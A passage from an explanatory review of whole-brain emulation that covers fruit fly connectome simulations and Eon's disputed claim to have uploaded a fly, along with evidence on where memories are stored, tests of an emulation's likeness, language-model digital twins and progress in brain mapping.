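Other predictive models do let their units interact, so they can be tested on whether they respond correctly to interference. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports that the generic networks most researchers use, after training on recordings, generalised poorly to trials in which experimenters used light to alter the activity of neurons. The realistic features tested included spiking and separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and some of them improved the predictions, both in simulated data and in real mice. So a model can predict undisturbed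 activity well for the wrong reasons, and building in more of the biology seems to help it predict the effects of interference.

Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, go further in that direction. Their model of the mouse's primary visual cortex has about 67,000 neurons and draws on electron-microscope maps, measurements of synapses and cells, and recordings of spikes. They trained it only on brief responses to drifting stripes, and it generalised to new contrasts and natural scenes. The model could be an emulation of a piece of cortex, because its parts correspond to neurons and synapses. But its builders had to combine data from different experiments, and the lobster results suggest that training could have found settings that work but don't match those of any actual mouse.

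### Measuring everything in one animal

Researchers need to measure wiring, activity and the effects of stimulation in the same animal to settle how far wiring determines brain activity. No existing dataset has all three for a whole brain. The MICrONS team mapped wiring and recorded activity in one small region of a mouse's brain, but didn't directly stimulate the neurons. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in worms and measured activity, but took the wiring from other worms.

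In the experiment, researchers would first record as many neurons as possible in a living animal while activating them in turn. They would then map the same animal's wiring and label its important molecules. They could build one model from the wiring alone, another from the wiring and the molecules, and a third that also used some of the recordings. Each model would have to predict the effects of stimulations that its builders hadn't seen.

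If the model with wiring and molecules did well, a dead brain might contain enough information for an emulation. If only the model with recordings did well, human emulation would face a serious obstacle, because single-cell recordings reach very few of a person's neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the best recordings cover about 50% of the neurons in the worm and about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, which have about 100,000 neurons. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. Most of these recordings last minutes to hours and sample too slowly to detect individual spikes.

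Time is a further obstacle. At one stimulation every 30 seconds, activating each of the 188 neurons in a worm's head once would take 94 minutes, more than twice as long as Randi and colleagues' longest sessions. A larval zebrafish would take about five weeks. Researchers could stimulate faster, or activate several neurons at once, but in anything larger than a worm they would probably still have to choose which neurons to measure. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory could help them choose, because it estimates which recordings would most improve predictions for the other neurons.

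## What the fruit fly simulations show

The worm's wiring map predicted the spread of signals very poorly. The most encouraging evidence that a wiring map can predict neural activity comes from the fruit fly, which has several hundred times as many neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned a slightly earlier version of the map into a running model and tested its predictions on living flies.

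### A brain made of identical neurons

The model has 127,400 neurons, and every one is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Two equations describe what a neuron does between spikes:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input it is receiving, also in millivolts. Input pushes the voltage away from rest, then fades within a few milliseconds, and the voltage leaks back. If the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. When neuron A fires, the input g of each neuron it connects to changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

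w = ± (number of synapses from A) × 0.275 mV

The sign is plus if A excites other neurons and minus if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues took the signs from software that uses the microscope images to predict which chemical messenger each neuron releases. The only number they tuned was the 0.275, which they chose so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a feeding motor neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate.

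If A has ten excitatory synapses onto B and B is at rest, one spike from A raises B's input by 2.75 mV. The input fades before the voltage can rise that far, so B's voltage peaks only 0.43 mV above rest, about nine milliseconds later. B needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, which would take simultaneous spikes through about 162 excitatory synapses, or 182 if 20 inhibitory synapses were active at the same moment. Repeated spikes add up, however, so neurons firing 100 times a second through about 51 synapses would keep B's average voltage at the threshold.

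### Sugar, water and dust

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 shuffled versions, so the result depends on the fly's particular wiring.

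Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could make MN9 fire. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attractive, would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues activated these neurons with light in real flies and saw the same effect. They also silenced six types of neuron that the model identified as necessary for drinking water, and silencing five of the six reduced drinking.

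Counting synapses on the map would not have predicted the model's best grooming result. A fly cleans its antennae when touch-sensitive neurons in them detect a disturbance. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons suppress the second group, though the researchers hadn't yet tested that explanation in flies.

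The model missed the role of a feeding neuron called Usnea, which probably signals with a neuropeptide. It also failed on a neuron called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. No neuron in the model fires until the senses are stimulated, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to lift.

That silence keeps the model below level 3 of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, which requires basic brain activity such as waking or sleep. It is better described as a level 2 database that can reproduce a few circuits when prompted. With a synapse-level connectome and spiking point neurons, it comes fairly close to Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a minimal brain emulation. But it includes only about 91% of the neurons in the finished map, enough to meet their first coverage threshold but not their later one. Its identical neurons also hardly provide the diversity of cell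 types that the definition calls for.

### Where the 91% comes from

In March 2026 Andregg wrote that Eon's uploaded fly "has 91% behavior accuracy". The number comes from the 2024 paper, in which Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of their model's predictions with experiments and found that 91% agreed.

The researchers tested 106 of those 164 predictions in a single screen, activating one type of neuron at a time in real flies and watching whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted movement for 11 of the 106 types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of those produced some. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This is probably the source of the "95% accuracy" in Eon's launch text, which Human Progress reproduced. But only 14 of the types moved the proboscis, so always predicting no movement would have been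 right 87% of the time. On the other 58 predictions, the model was right 84% of the time.

The 91% measures how often a brain model without a body correctly predicted the effect of switching particular neurons on or off in two well-studied circuits. It doesn't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces, and Eon's technical account gives no accuracy figure for the simulated fly with a body.

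84% is still very good for a model with one tuned number. The result depends on correctly assigning which connections excite and which inhibit. Glutamate can do either in flies, and the researchers assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed that it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the rate of false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

### A visual system trained to see motion

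Shiu and colleagues did not train their model, but Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used training to estimate properties that the wiring doesn't specify. Their model covers the motion-detecting pathways behind one eye, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They fixed the connections and left 734 parameters to be learned, such as how quickly each cell type responds and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. They then trained the network to estimate movement in film clips, without showing it any neural recordings from flies.

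They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Experimenters had established whether 32 cell types respond to brightening or darkening, and the typical prediction across the ten versions was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted which two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect the direction of motion.

The model needed both the full wiring and the training to perform well. With the full wiring and random settings, it still sorted cells into brightening and darkening types, but it predicted direction poorly. Training with only the average connections between cell types also gave poor results. This suggests that training a model on a circuit's task can make up for some of the gaps in a connectome, provided that the modellers know what the task is. They know it for motion detection, but nobody could specify it for most of the human cortex.

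Even with the same wiring and task, training sometimes produced networks that worked differently. One type of T4 cell detects upward motion in real flies. In the simulations, it detected upward motion in some versions, detected downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in a third group. The upward versions performed best, but their average error was only 0.4% lower than that of the downward versions. As with the lobster's rhythm, good performance is weak evidence that a simulation has the right mechanism.

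The model can't represent an individual fly, because its wiring doesn't come from a single fly. Lappalainen and colleagues combined partial maps from two datasets into a template and repeated it across 721 columns of the eye. The model is a fragment of a species-generic emulation, which is level 4 on the ladder, but it covers too little of the brain to count as any level by itself.

### How Eon built its fly

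Eon joined these two models to a body. In early March 2026 its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly walking through a sandpit, stopping to groom and then eating. Andregg followed on 8 March with the announcement that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, which he called "a real uploaded animal". Two days later Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the system. It repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds:

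1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae.
2. Shiu and colleagues' brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. One sets forward speed, two steer, and others start grooming. MN9 starts feeding.
4. Controllers that other training had already taught to imitate real flies turn the commands into movements of a published body model, NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints. The movement changes what the fly senses.

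Lappalainen and colleagues' model feeds visual signals into the brain model, but Eon calls these signals somewhat "decorative" because they barely affect what the fly does.

Andregg said in his announcement that FlyWire's scan didn't include the body, so Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons, and that the simulated neurons have no plasticity, so the fly can't form long-term memories. According to the technical account, the team also chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body, and used only a few of the more than 1,000 in a real fly. Hunger, hormones and other internal states are largely missing. Eon also says the results don't yet prove that structure alone can produce everything a fly does.

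### Whether it was an upload

The sharpest criticism came from people who want uploading to work. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Hayworth, who was privately advising Eon, told the company not to say it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence. He later accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the scientists who eventually do it properly.

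In Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston objects on technical grounds that the brain model only sends commands like "go forward" or "turn left" to a separate controller, which can already produce the leg movements for walking. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to produce those movements. If three rules replaced the connectome (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk), the video would look much the same.

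Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly argues that even a random signal could produce behaviour that looks like a fly's if the body corrects errors and the environment offers only one sensible action at a time. The foundation wants modellers to compare the simulated brain's internal activity with a living fly's, including when the fly isn't doing a task.

They are right about the video. Lifelike movement is weak evidence of a lifelike brain. Janelia Research Campus' *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly, which walks and flies under the control of a network trained on real flies' movements. Eon's virtual fly can't fly. Its feeding and grooming signals do pass through circuits that Shiu and colleagues had tested, but those tests were finished in 2024, and the embodied version adds little evidence to them. Eon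 could easily have tested how much the connectome contributed by running the same body with shuffled wiring, but its account describes no such comparison.

Andregg replied, in comments to The Verge that Preserving Hope quotes, that he doesn't think of uploading "as a binary concept" and that there are different levels of it. The roadmap also has levels, so that idea is reasonable. Zeleznikow-Johnston answers that Shiu and colleagues' model would then have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as would almost any model that uses anatomical wiring. The roadmap's levels don't help Eon much either, because a simulated brain that is silent at rest and can't learn remains below level 3 even with a body.

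### The male fly and the video games

The missing nerve cord became available a few months later, on 3 September 2026, when an international consortium released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, joined through an intact neck. Reconstructing its 166,700 neurons took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The whole map comes from one animal, as Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* notes. It is roughly a level 1b result, a complete scan, and its catalogue of cell types supplies part of level 2.

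The cord seems to control much of what the body does. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that another map of a fly's brain and cord, which came out in June, suggests that local circuits near the relevant body parts control many behaviours. Researchers told The Transmitter that central brain regions may act more like supervisors. This makes Eon's idea of steering the body with a few high-level commands a little more realistic, but it also means that Eon replaced a good part of the fly's own control system with software.

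Within days, hobbyists were connecting the male map to video games. Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) traces the craze to Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science student at Georgia Tech, who put a simulated fly into *Minecraft* on 5 September. Others had the fly park cars and slice kebabs. Gizmodo (2026) describes a version of *Doom* in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons, the resulting activity operates the controls, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. In a *Super Mario 64* version, Mario repeatedly bumps into walls. Developers said these were computations based on biological data, not uploaded minds.

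Mineault looked for the code behind the demonstrations and found that most of what he could check didn't complete the loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays *Beat Saber*, a game about slashing blocks in time to music, had trained so heavily on one song that it had in effect memorised the moves. It made little use of what it saw and couldn't play other songs. Other projects trained a flexible program to translate the connectome's activity into button presses, or adjusted the connections themselves until the score improved. A flexible enough program can get good results from almost any active network, so the fly's wiring may contribute nothing.

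Cho and colleagues' comparison with scrambled networks shows that the fly's wiring can still matter after training. Without such a comparison, the games don't belong anywhere on the ladder. Mineault still welcomes them for getting people interested, and thinks the nerve cord could make simulations with virtual bodies much better. He considers getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into movement to be still a research problem.

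### Any fly, but no particular fly

Each full map comes from a single animal, but none of these models shows anything about an individual. Shiu and colleagues tested predictions from one dead fly's wiring on other, living flies. The predictions succeeded because flies share the circuits for feeding and grooming, so they don't show that the model captured anything specific to the mapped fly. Giving every neuron the same electrical properties also removes many of the differences between individuals. None of these projects tried the roadmap's test for level 5, which uses a trained insect.

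The simulations show no sign of general ability either. A species-generic fly would have to court, fight, sleep and learn, and neither Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model nor Eon's fly can learn. The 2024 model does support the hope, set out in the roadmap, of reproducing behaviour without a theory of the whole brain, but only for a few reflexes, and it relied on researchers who already knew which neurons to stimulate and which to watch.

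Small differences in wiring can also change behavior. Only about 12% of neurons in the male brain are wired differently from those in the female brain, but these differences help the two sexes respond differently to the same stimuli. A model that is 90% right could therefore still produce the wrong behavior, such as courtship instead of escape.

Flies are especially well suited to predicting behaviour from wiring. Mineault points out that their connections are much the same from one fly to the next. The male map has 11,710 cell types, averaging about 14 neurons each, that researchers can recognise in other flies. A modeller can look up what a given neuron does, and an experimenter can breed flies in which light activates only neurons of that type. In mammalian cortex, huge numbers of neurons belong to the same type, and two neighbouring neurons of one type may have come to do different things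 through learning.

If the fly results apply to people at all, they should apply best to inborn reflexes, such as a newborn's sucking. A person's vocabulary and childhood memories depend on connections that experience has adjusted, and no other brain has the same adjustments to test a prediction on.

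## What must be captured to reproduce one individual

The fly models reproduced circuits that every fly has. Much of a human brain is also common to the species, including its regions, its cell types and probably the basic rules by which it learns. Modellers who wanted to emulate Anna could take all of that from other people's brains, but they could get her memories, her skills and most of her character only from her own.

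Identical twins have nearly the same genes but different memories, so a genome can't supply most of what makes Anna an individual, though it does supply some. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene whose protein breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. Researchers have linked a common variant to better working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a few seconds. A DNA test would easily show which variant Anna has. Her memories are much harder to capture, because she has so many of them and nobody knows exactly what physical form they take.

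### Memories in synapses

In the textbook view, a memory consists of changes in the strength of synapses. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that rapid stimulation of nerve fibres made later signals across their synapses stronger, a lasting effect called long-term potentiation. Slow stimulation has the opposite effect, long-term depression. If a rat hears a tone just before a shock, the synapses that carry the sound to fear-related neurons should grow stronger, so the tone alone will frighten the rat next time.

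An engram is the physical trace of a memory. To study one, researchers use genes that switch on when a neuron is very active. *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders* explains that these genes let researchers label the neurons that are active while an animal learns and make those neurons sensitive to light. Researchers can later use light to reactivate the same neurons.

*Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reviews results from the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Liu and colleagues reactivated cells that had been active while mice learned to fear a place, which was enough to trigger recall. Denny and colleagues silenced such cells, and the mice showed less fear. Ramirez and colleagues created false memories by reactivating cells that carried an earlier memory.

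These experiments identify cells that take part in a memory, but they don't show that synapses hold it. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) describes two experiments that come closer to showing this. Nabavi and colleagues created a fear memory, switched it off and brought it back by using light to strengthen and weaken particular synapses. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues studied dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where a neuron receives synapses. When they erased the spines that had formed while animals learned a task, the animals lost that memory but not others. This is encouraging for emulation because electron microscopes can image spines.

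### Memories inside cells

Gershman doesn't think even these experiments settle the matter. If cells hold memories internally but need synapses to act on them, changing the synapses will switch a memory off and on even though it isn't stored there, just as cutting and reconnecting a loudspeaker's wires stops and restarts the music without damaging the record.

Synapses also seem too changeable to hold a memory for decades. According to *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, most synaptic proteins have half-lives of two to five days. With a half-life of three days, fewer than one in a thousand of the original molecules would remain after a month. A memory could still outlast its molecules, according to the review, if the synapse replaced them one by one and kept its strength. But whole spines can vanish too. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025),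 in *What are memories made of?*, note that spines on hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places on rewarming, so something other than the spines themselves must store their locations.

The most striking evidence that memories are stored inside cells comes from the sea slug *Aplysia*. Researchers sensitised some slugs so that they reacted more strongly to touch, then injected RNA from these slugs into untrained ones, which became more sensitive too. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* cautions that the study didn't establish RNA as the store, and that careful attempts to replicate older claims of memory transfer, in flatworms and rodents, had failed. The effect also worked by making sensory neurons more excitable, which is very different from transferring a memory of particular events.

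Gershman proposes a compromise in which molecules inside cells store facts about how the world works, while synapses store what the brain needs to interpret its senses quickly. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* defends the textbook view, but it also counts chemical changes inside cells as part of the theory. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much each mechanism contributes.

If synapses store nearly all of Anna's memory, a good enough map of them would capture it. If much of it is stored inside the cells, an emulation built from that map might have her reactions but lack much of what she knows. To capture the rest, the scan would also have to record molecules. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, suggest that an engram may be a pattern of cause and effect that different physical structures can produce. In that case, there may be no single kind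 of structure for a scanner to look for in every brain.

### What neuroscientists believe

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists because a well-known 2016 review had claimed a "clear consensus" that memories are stored in assemblies of synapses. Between August and October 2024, they received responses from 33 people who had published on engrams or related topics and 279 who had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, for a total of 312.

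Of the survey respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections between neurons and in synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. But a majority also said that a scan would need to measure the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules to extract a memory. The two answers are compatible because a synapse's strength depends partly on its receptors, which are molecules.

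Only 45.6% agreed that anyone could in principle read a specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain that included its biomolecules, and 32.1% disagreed. Many thought that reading it would also require recordings of activity or information about the animal's experiences. These doubts matter less for emulation, because an emulation could use a memory without anyone having decoded it.

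The survey then described an animal's brain that technicians had preserved perfectly with chemical fixatives and cold. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that, in theory, an emulation built from that brain could reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour if the only activity recordings came from other members of the species. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the animal's own brain cells while it was alive. The lower figure is more relevant to humans, because researchers can record so few of a person's neurons.

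On the easier question of whether the preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some memories, the median estimate was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median for a complete emulation was almost as high, which is odd because decoding a few memories would take much less information. Perhaps people who think that any memories survive preservation tend to think that nearly all do.

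Only 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the conference group replied, and one author works at the European Biostasis Foundation. The invitation mentioned only memory, though, which should have limited the bias towards people who favour brain preservation. The engram researchers were less optimistic about decoding than the others, with a median of 30% against 50%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

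### Learning, from milliseconds to weeks

A perfect scan would record Anna's brain at one moment. To stay like her, the emulation would also have to change as she would have, and brains change at several speeds.

| Timescale | What changes | What an emulation would lack without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Any brain activity |
| Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Recently used synapses become briefly weaker or stronger | Normal responses to rapid or repeated signals |
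| Minutes to hours | Synapses undergo long-term potentiation and depression | New memories |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | Lasting changes to the wiring |

The equations for the fastest synaptic changes are well established. Slower changes depend on more complicated chemistry, including the production of new proteins, and modellers usually leave them out. An emulation of Anna with frozen synapses might greet her sister by name and follow a conversation for a few minutes, because ongoing neural activity can keep recent words in mind. Afterwards it would have no memory of the visit. People with severe amnesia have a similar problem, but they can usually still learn new skills by practising, which the emulation couldn't do. It might also soon stop behaving normally, since brains continually adjust their synapses to keep activity within a healthy range.

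Adding plasticity introduces a different risk. In the roadmap's equation x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), the state x includes the strength of every synapse. An error in the scanned value of x means the emulation lacks some memory or skill from the start, but if the modellers get the update rule f wrong, the emulation may seem perfect on its first day and become less like Anna with every week of experience.

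Suppose a faulty rule adds an extra 1% to a synapse's strength each day. If nothing corrects the error, after a year the synapse will be about 38 times as strong as it should be. If another process removes a tenth of the accumulated error each day, the excess levels off at about 10%. A small mistake could therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on how well the emulated brain corrects itself, so the modellers would also have to get the correcting process right.

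Drugs give some idea of how easily learning can be altered. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories, and some antidepressants change how people react to emotional events. Neither quickly changes the brain's wiring. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore come to resemble Anna as she would be after years on such a drug. Her family would recognise her, but she would remember different things and respond to them differently.

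Existing rules may be wrong by more than that. In the best-known one, a synapse changes only if the neurons on either side of it fire within about 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other. Slower chemical signals can extend this window to seconds. Yet Gershman cites experiments in which animals learned to avoid a sweet taste after a single exposure, even though they became ill as much as 12 hours later. An emulation that relied on the standard rule might never learn to connect an illness with food eaten hours earlier.

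Some drift is normal, since Anna would have changed too. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) compares a person to the weather, which nobody can predict months ahead even though the climate is predictable. On this view, a copy should have the same range of likely responses to each situation as the original would, given the same history, but it need not do exactly what the original did six months later. This standard is sensible but hard to apply after a destructive scan, when no living Anna remains to show how she would have changed. Researchers could apply it more easily to mice, by comparing how a group of emulations and their living littermates learn over several months.

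### Testing for likeness

Many owners can pick out their own dog by its behaviour, so in an early test an owner could compare their dog with its emulation. Brunet suggests scoring such comparisons by how often a judge can tell the original from the copy. If the judge is right with frequency p, the judge's advantage is |2p − 1|, and the copy's likeness is 1 minus the advantage. An owner who correctly identified the real dog in 65 of 100 pairs of recordings would have an advantage of 0.3, giving a likeness of 0.7.

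A high score might only mean that the recordings showed things any dog of that breed would do. Asking the owner to pick their dog's emulation from emulations of several similar dogs would be more informative. Even then, the owner would be judging habits, and could easily miss the loss of a memory that the dog had no occasion to use.

People who know Anna could question her emulation, in the personalised Turing test that Sandberg and Bostrom imagined. Brunet stresses that the result depends on who the judges are and how long they have. In one ordinary Turing test, judges mistook GPT-4.5, a language model playing a persona, for the human more than 70% of the time. But those judges were strangers, and an invented character can fool strangers. Anna's sister would be harder to fool, especially over several months. Brunet knows of no study in which judges spent weeks or months with a candidate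 copy of someone.

Close relatives can also overlook differences. In a study of 248 people caring for patients with neurodegenerative disease, which Brunet cites, changes in a patient's moral character contributed more than memory loss to the carer's feeling that the patient had become someone else. If Anna's sister judges the same way, she might accept an emulation as Anna if it had her kindness and humour but lacked many of her memories.

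Private memories would help to detect such losses. Before the scan, Anna could write down things that nobody else knows and seal the list. Correct answers to questions about the list would be strong evidence that the emulation had her memories, provided that nobody had used the list to build it. They would be weaker evidence of how many had survived. If the emulation had lost a random 1% of her memories, it would still have about a 60% chance of answering all 50 questions correctly in a 50-question test. The list would also include only memories that Anna could recall when she wrote it, which are probably the strongest ones.

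Wrong answers are also hard to interpret, because Anna herself would forget things. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* reports that mice remembered an object a day after seeing it but not two weeks later, and that stimulating the engram cells with light improved recall. So a memory can survive in a brain that fails to retrieve it, and an emulation might fail a question even though the scan captured the answer. Testing Anna twice before the scan would at least show how often she failed the questions herself.

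Linssen and Koene propose a battery of tests that includes the N-back task, in which people watch a series of letters and respond whenever the current letter matches the one a set number of places earlier. Recordings of the emulation's network could reveal problems that conversation might not. For example, if the computer updates its neurons in time steps that are too long, the neurons can start firing together artificially.

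A battery like this should be good at finding damage, but it is less useful for showing that an undamaged emulation is Anna's, because many people have similar scores. Testing straight after the transfer, as Linssen and Koene suggest, would also miss most of the drift from faulty learning rules. An emulation with frozen synapses might do well on the N-back task, which takes seconds, but would be unable to say the next day what the test had been. The tests would therefore have to continue for months, with Anna's own variation before the scan as a guide to how much change to expect.

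Even then, people would disagree about what counts as passing. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) points out that the criteria depend on assumptions about the mind, such as whether a subjective sense of self has to survive. He also raises the ethics of discarding imperfect emulations while searching for a good one. If emulations can be conscious, technicians might delete nineteen conscious emulations of Anna for failing the tests before keeping the twentieth.

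### Language models that imitate a person

Some researchers skip the brain and build a "digital twin" from what a person says. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the most thorough attempt so far. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants also completed surveys. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and asked it to answer other questions as each participant would. The questions came from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family.

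| Source of the answers | Answers that matched the participant's |
| --- | --- |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

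With the interview and survey answers, the twins were about 92% as accurate as the participants' own repeat answers. This figure overstates how closely they matched the individual, because always giving the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale. The twins covered about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, which is still impressive for a few hours of material.

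They did no better than demographic facts at predicting participants' choices in economic games with real money. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a similar weakness across 19 studies on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. Each digital twin had access to its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model that knew only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. For a typical question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was about 0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

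*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that, in an earlier test, the same kind of twin was 71.7% accurate on questions held back from the original survey, or about 88% of people's consistency with themselves. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the accuracy was slightly lower than the average in the 19 new studies and the earlier test didn't compare the twins with a model that knew only demographic facts. Park and colleagues used a newer model, so some of the gap between their results and those of Peng and colleagues may already be out of date. But even the newer model's results suggest that interviews reveal more about a person's settled opinions than about what they would do with real money at stake.

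A model can also have a small average error without capturing any particular person. If most people score near the middle of a personality scale, a model that always predicts the middle will be close on average, even though it doesn't distinguish one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' predictions of personality scores stayed close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4, now an old model, was the most convincing exception, but only in some respects.

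Better accuracy would not turn these twins into individual emulations. In the main experiment by Park and colleagues, the same language model played all 1,052 people, and only the text it received about them differed. The average interview was 6,491 words long, about 40 kilobytes. Recording the strength of each of Anna's 100 trillion or more synapses, at one byte each, would take at least 100 terabytes. Much of that data would be irrelevant or the same in other people, but a two-hour interview can't include most of what she remembers. As with the model trained on a diary, a question about anything she left out would produce a guess.

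Nothing inside the twin corresponds to Anna's neurons either, so researchers couldn't use it to find out how a stroke in a particular region would affect her, or expect it to forget and learn at her pace. This may not matter to people who want to predict her vote or preserve her advice for her grandchildren, and a twin is far cheaper than a brain scan.

### Stanford's twin of the human brain

The Stanford Digital Brain Project starts with brain activity instead of words. Its plan amounts to about 140 hours of imaging per participant over five years. The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's feasibility and scientific usefulness. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), participants in the first round will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Functional MRI will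 locate their brain activity to within millimetres, and magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, will time it to within milliseconds.

The institute plans to train one predictive model across many participants, which would produce a twin of the human brain in general. The institute hopes the model will eventually help doctors identify meaningful differences between patients, so it may well capture something about individuals, such as an unusual response to speech. But 140 hours in a scanner would not reveal the synapses that hold a person's memories, because many different arrangements of synapses could produce the same scan.

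The project has a bolder hypothesis that partly answers this objection. The institute proposes that a model forced to match behaviour and both kinds of imaging will describe brain activity in finer detail than either kind of imaging does, rivalling recordings from inside the brain. This is possible if human brains have enough in common for the model to fill in the missing detail. Researchers could check its predictions against recordings from epilepsy patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. If the predictions were right, the method would be very useful to neuroscience, but it would have worked by relying on what brains share, which doesn't include Anna's memory of a particular thunderstorm.

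## Whether emulation could arrive in time to affect artificial general intelligence

An emulation that preserved a specific person's memories would be harder to build than one that merely worked like a human brain. The second kind would be enough to change how artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, but only if someone built it before AI developers reached AGI by other means. That looks unlikely as of December 2026, because nobody has mapped the wiring of any mammal's whole brain, while AI is already good at programming and mathematics and is still improving quickly.

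### How far mapping has got

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worm | About 300 | Complete since 1986, with about ten more worms since |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged and traced by software, with correction unfinished when last reported |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, including one male with his nerve cord |
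| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain, only partly corrected |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

Work on fish and mice was still going on in September 2026, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm map and costs roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Mouse neurons are larger and branch more, and Schons estimates that correcting the software's tracing alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. The full cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human to map either whole brain for around $1 billion.

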